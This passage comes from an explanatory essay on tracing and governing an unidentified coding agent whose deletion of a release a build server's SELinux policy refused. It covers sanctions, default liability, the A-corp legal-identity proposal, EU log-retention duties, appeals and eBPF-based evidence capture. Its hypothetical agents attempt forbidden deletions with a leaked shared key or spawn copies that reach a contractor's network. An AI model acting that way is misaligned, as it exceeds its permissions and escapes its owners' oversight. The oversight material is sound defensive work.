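| The owner | 300 | 0.2 | 60 | More than 40% |
| The owner | More than 500 | 0.2 | More than 100 | None |

A control that blocks 98% of ordinary attempts may block a smaller share of an attacker's, because the attacker looks for a route the rule doesn't cover. The administrator should therefore treat these percentages as a minimum.

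Better attribution also reduces the sanction needed. If session certificates raised the chance of a sanction from 0.2 to 0.8, a sanction above 125 would be enough to deter. But this calculation applies only to owners who weigh the gain against the expected sanction. If A1 misread a path, there was no gain to outweigh, and a sanction can only make Ana more careful next time.

The administrator could also raise the chance of punishing the culprit by punishing everyone who holds the key. Dillbary and Miceli's (2023) economic model of collective punishment includes the size of the punished group along with the severity of the punishment and the probability of detection. If the culprit is certainly one of three key holders, punishing all three makes the chance 1, and a sanction just above 100 each is enough to deter the action. About two thirds of the total punishment then falls on innocent people.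 The policy might make key holders guard the key better, but it wouldn't deter an intruder, who could get the whole team suspended by attempting a forbidden deletion. Replacing the shared key also affects everyone, but it fixes the problem without accusing anyone.

### Who should answer by default

Someone still has to deal with the incident while the owner is unknown. There are four obvious candidates.

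The account holder is usually the easiest to find. For `deploy`, that could be the team's lead, if the company has assigned the account to a named person. Holding the lead accountable encourages the team to protect its key and stop sharing it. However, the lead may have had no part in the attempt and no way to prevent it, especially if the key leaked from somebody else's laptop.

The host runs the machine that the agent used. If that machine is a rented server, the cloud company can disconnect it within minutes and has the customer's payment details. But the company can't judge most of what its customers do, and if hosts had to pay for all their customers' misconduct, they would probably refuse to host agents or demand identity documents from everyone.

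The deployer, who is the agent's owner, is the best person to bear the consequences because they chose to run the agent, gave it its task and benefit from its work. But making the deployer the default is circular, since the deployer is the person the administrator can't find.

The model vendor may be able to find the session in its logs, can improve its model for every customer at once, and has more money than most owners. But it can't tell whose server a command will affect, and if vendors always paid, owners would have less reason to be careful. A privately run model also has no vendor to ask.

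The setting determines how far any of them can act. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. In Ana's company, management can require the lead to answer for `deploy`. Companies that share a release platform can write a default into their agreement. On the open internet, a victim has no comparable way to impose a default.

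It seems best for the account holder to respond first and explain what the team knows, while the host and vendor preserve their records and answer authorised requests. The company that runs the build server can cover repair costs until someone finds the deployer, who should then reimburse it if at fault. Nobody should face a personal sanction merely for being the easiest to find.

### Giving agents a legal identity

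*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes using law to make the deployer easier to find. It begins with an imaginary household that asks an assistant to improve its internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself and consults other companies' models. Three months later, federal agents arrive because one of the AIs involved used a defence contractor's network. Some of the AIs no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the connection to that network.

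One account distinguishes two ways of identifying an agent. Thin identity connects an agent's action to a human who can answer for it. Thick identity picks out the agent itself, as something with stable goals that a penalty could influence. On this account, users and developers are likely to resist thin identity, since anyone who might be liable for an agent has a reason to keep it hard to trace.

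Arbel and colleagues argue that holding only people liable would not be enough. An agent's owner may be abroad or have no money, and even a careful owner can't watch every decision. They compare this with a legal system that could hold Wal-Mart liable for an employee's violence but could never hold the employee liable. But penalizing the wrong agent achieves nothing. They imagine twins, Anna and Betty, and suppose that Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't change what Betty does.

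Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal entity that AI systems run and identifiable people own. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Its managing agent would hold a cryptographic key and issue other agents tokens that grant limited permissions, such as spending up to $100. The law would treat anything done with a valid token as the A-corp's act. A public registry would let others check a token within a fraction of a second. The owners' names would normally stay private.

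The refusal at 14:03 could be traced to an A-corp and its owner if the process presented a valid token that allowed adding releases but not deleting them, but not if it presented only the leaked `deploy` key. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to require registration and to make businesses check it, possibly with joint liability for those that don't. They doubt that voluntary registration would be enough, because some parties prefer anonymity and accident victims don't choose whom they deal with. People acting for themselves would need no new identification, so an agent could avoid the requirement by pretending to be a person.

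The A-corp also changes the deterrence calculation, because a court could take its property. Agents need money and computing power to pursue their goals, so Arbel and colleagues expect an A-corp's managers to avoid penalties and to share control only with agents that have similar goals. But they favour limited liability, under which owners normally risk only what they invested. With a gain of 100 and a 0.2 chance of sanction, an A-corp that holds 2 is no easier to deter than the disposable agent. To be deterred, it would need more than 500 in assets, or a court would have to make its owner pay. Existing law sometimes allows courts to do this when a company has too little capital, and Arbel and colleagues would apply that law firmly.

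Their incentive argument is weaker for short tasks. Friedman and Resnick assume that players don't know when they will leave, and note that players who do know have a reason to cheat just before they go. An agent that will stop in five minutes may have no further use for the A-corp's money. The thin half of the proposal is more useful for a build server, and a company can already get much of it by issuing tokens that identify both the user and the agent.

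### What the law requires people to record

The European Union's AI Act contains a specific duty to keep logs, but that duty doesn't apply yet. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use a high-risk AI system must keep the logs it generates automatically, as far as they control them. The retention period must suit the system's purpose and be at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* sets out the matching duty for providers, the companies that supply such systems.

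These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for many systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which the Parliament and Council adopted on 8 July, changed the timetable. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the regulation took effect on 27 July and postponed the high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

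A coding agent on a build server would not normally fall into these categories, although an agent that ranks job applicants could. Even for a high-risk system, it is doubtful that the duty covers a kernel's denial record, because the operating system, not the AI system, generates it. Keeping the record for six months also doesn't identify who attempted the action if the record didn't already show it. Six months is still a sensible minimum for keeping records of refusals that involve releases, keys or customer data, if data protection law allows it.

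### Appeals for wrongly blocked agents

Tests of ActPlane showed that wrong refusals are common enough to plan for. A blocked agent can report the error to its user but cannot appeal in its own right. Its owner can appeal, as can anyone the refusal harms, such as the customer whose password is in release 41.

An appeal also helps identify whose agent was blocked. If Ben asks why B1 couldn't remove the release, he tells the administrator that B1 is his. An intruder is unlikely to do the same. But Ben may stay silent if he expects to be punished for admitting that the agent was his, so the company should promise not to punish anyone merely for claiming a blocked session.

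The administrator still has to check the claim, since an intruder could pose as Ben to get the rule changed. If B1 had its own session certificate, Ben could sign the appeal with that certificate's private key, using `ssh-keygen -Y sign`. The signature would show that the appeal came from someone with access to that key. It could also support an anonymous appeal on a service that identifies its users only by their keys. A signature with the shared `deploy` key would not identify B1, so in that case the administrator should compare B1's transcript with the time and command in the denial record.

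Someone also needs the authority to decide. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, finds that companies often rely on an organisational chart for human oversight under the AI Act. It recommends evidence of a named reviewer, the reviewer's authority to decide, the triggers for intervention, the escalation route and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. The build server needs the same arrangements, with a deputy for nights and holidays.

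A successful appeal should lead to a narrow exception, such as permission to remove release 41 within ten minutes. For urgent cases, the publishing service could offer a function that hides a release from the public but keeps its files. B1 could then take the password offline at once, and the administrator could reverse the change if B1 was wrong.

### What to preserve at the moment of refusal

Both an appeal and an investigation depend on evidence that may disappear within seconds:

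| Evidence | When it may disappear | What it can help establish |
|---|---|---|
| Parent processes and their commands | When the processes exit | What started `rm` |
| Network connections and ports | When the connections close | Where the login came from, or which local agent made it |
| Control group and SELinux context | When the session ends | Which session the process belonged to |
| The SELinux policy in force | At the next policy update | Why the kernel refused |
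| Login record and key fingerprint | When the server deletes old logs | Which credential the process used |
| The harness's transcript | When the agent or its owner deletes it | What the agent read and what someone asked it to do |
| The model vendor's logs | Perhaps within weeks | Which customer's account ran the model |

A person can't react before `rm` exits, so the administrator has to automate the first steps. Recent Linux kernels emit the trace event `selinux_audited` when they log an SELinux denial. An eBPF program attached to this event can record the parent processes and send the refused process a signal to stop. A monitor can then freeze the whole login session with `systemctl freeze session-80.scope`, save the list of connections and copy everything to another machine. Freezing pauses the processes without ending them, so their memory and open files remain available.

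A1 should be frozen only after attempts on a few protected objects, such as releases and keys. Coding agents routinely run into minor refusals, so freezing A1 each time would make it useless. If A1 runs under Landlock, its launcher must also have enabled logging of denials.

Freezing the session can make its owner harder to trace, because a canary search works only if the agent goes on to read the planted text. An administrator who suspects an intruder may prefer to save the evidence, close the session and direct the next login with that key to a decoy server.

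The saved material may contain passwords and Ana's conversations with her agent. The administrator should encrypt it, restrict it to the named reviewer and log each time someone opens it. On the first day, he should also ask the cloud company and any likely model vendor to preserve their records, because the logs may be deleted before anyone can obtain a legal order for the customer's name.
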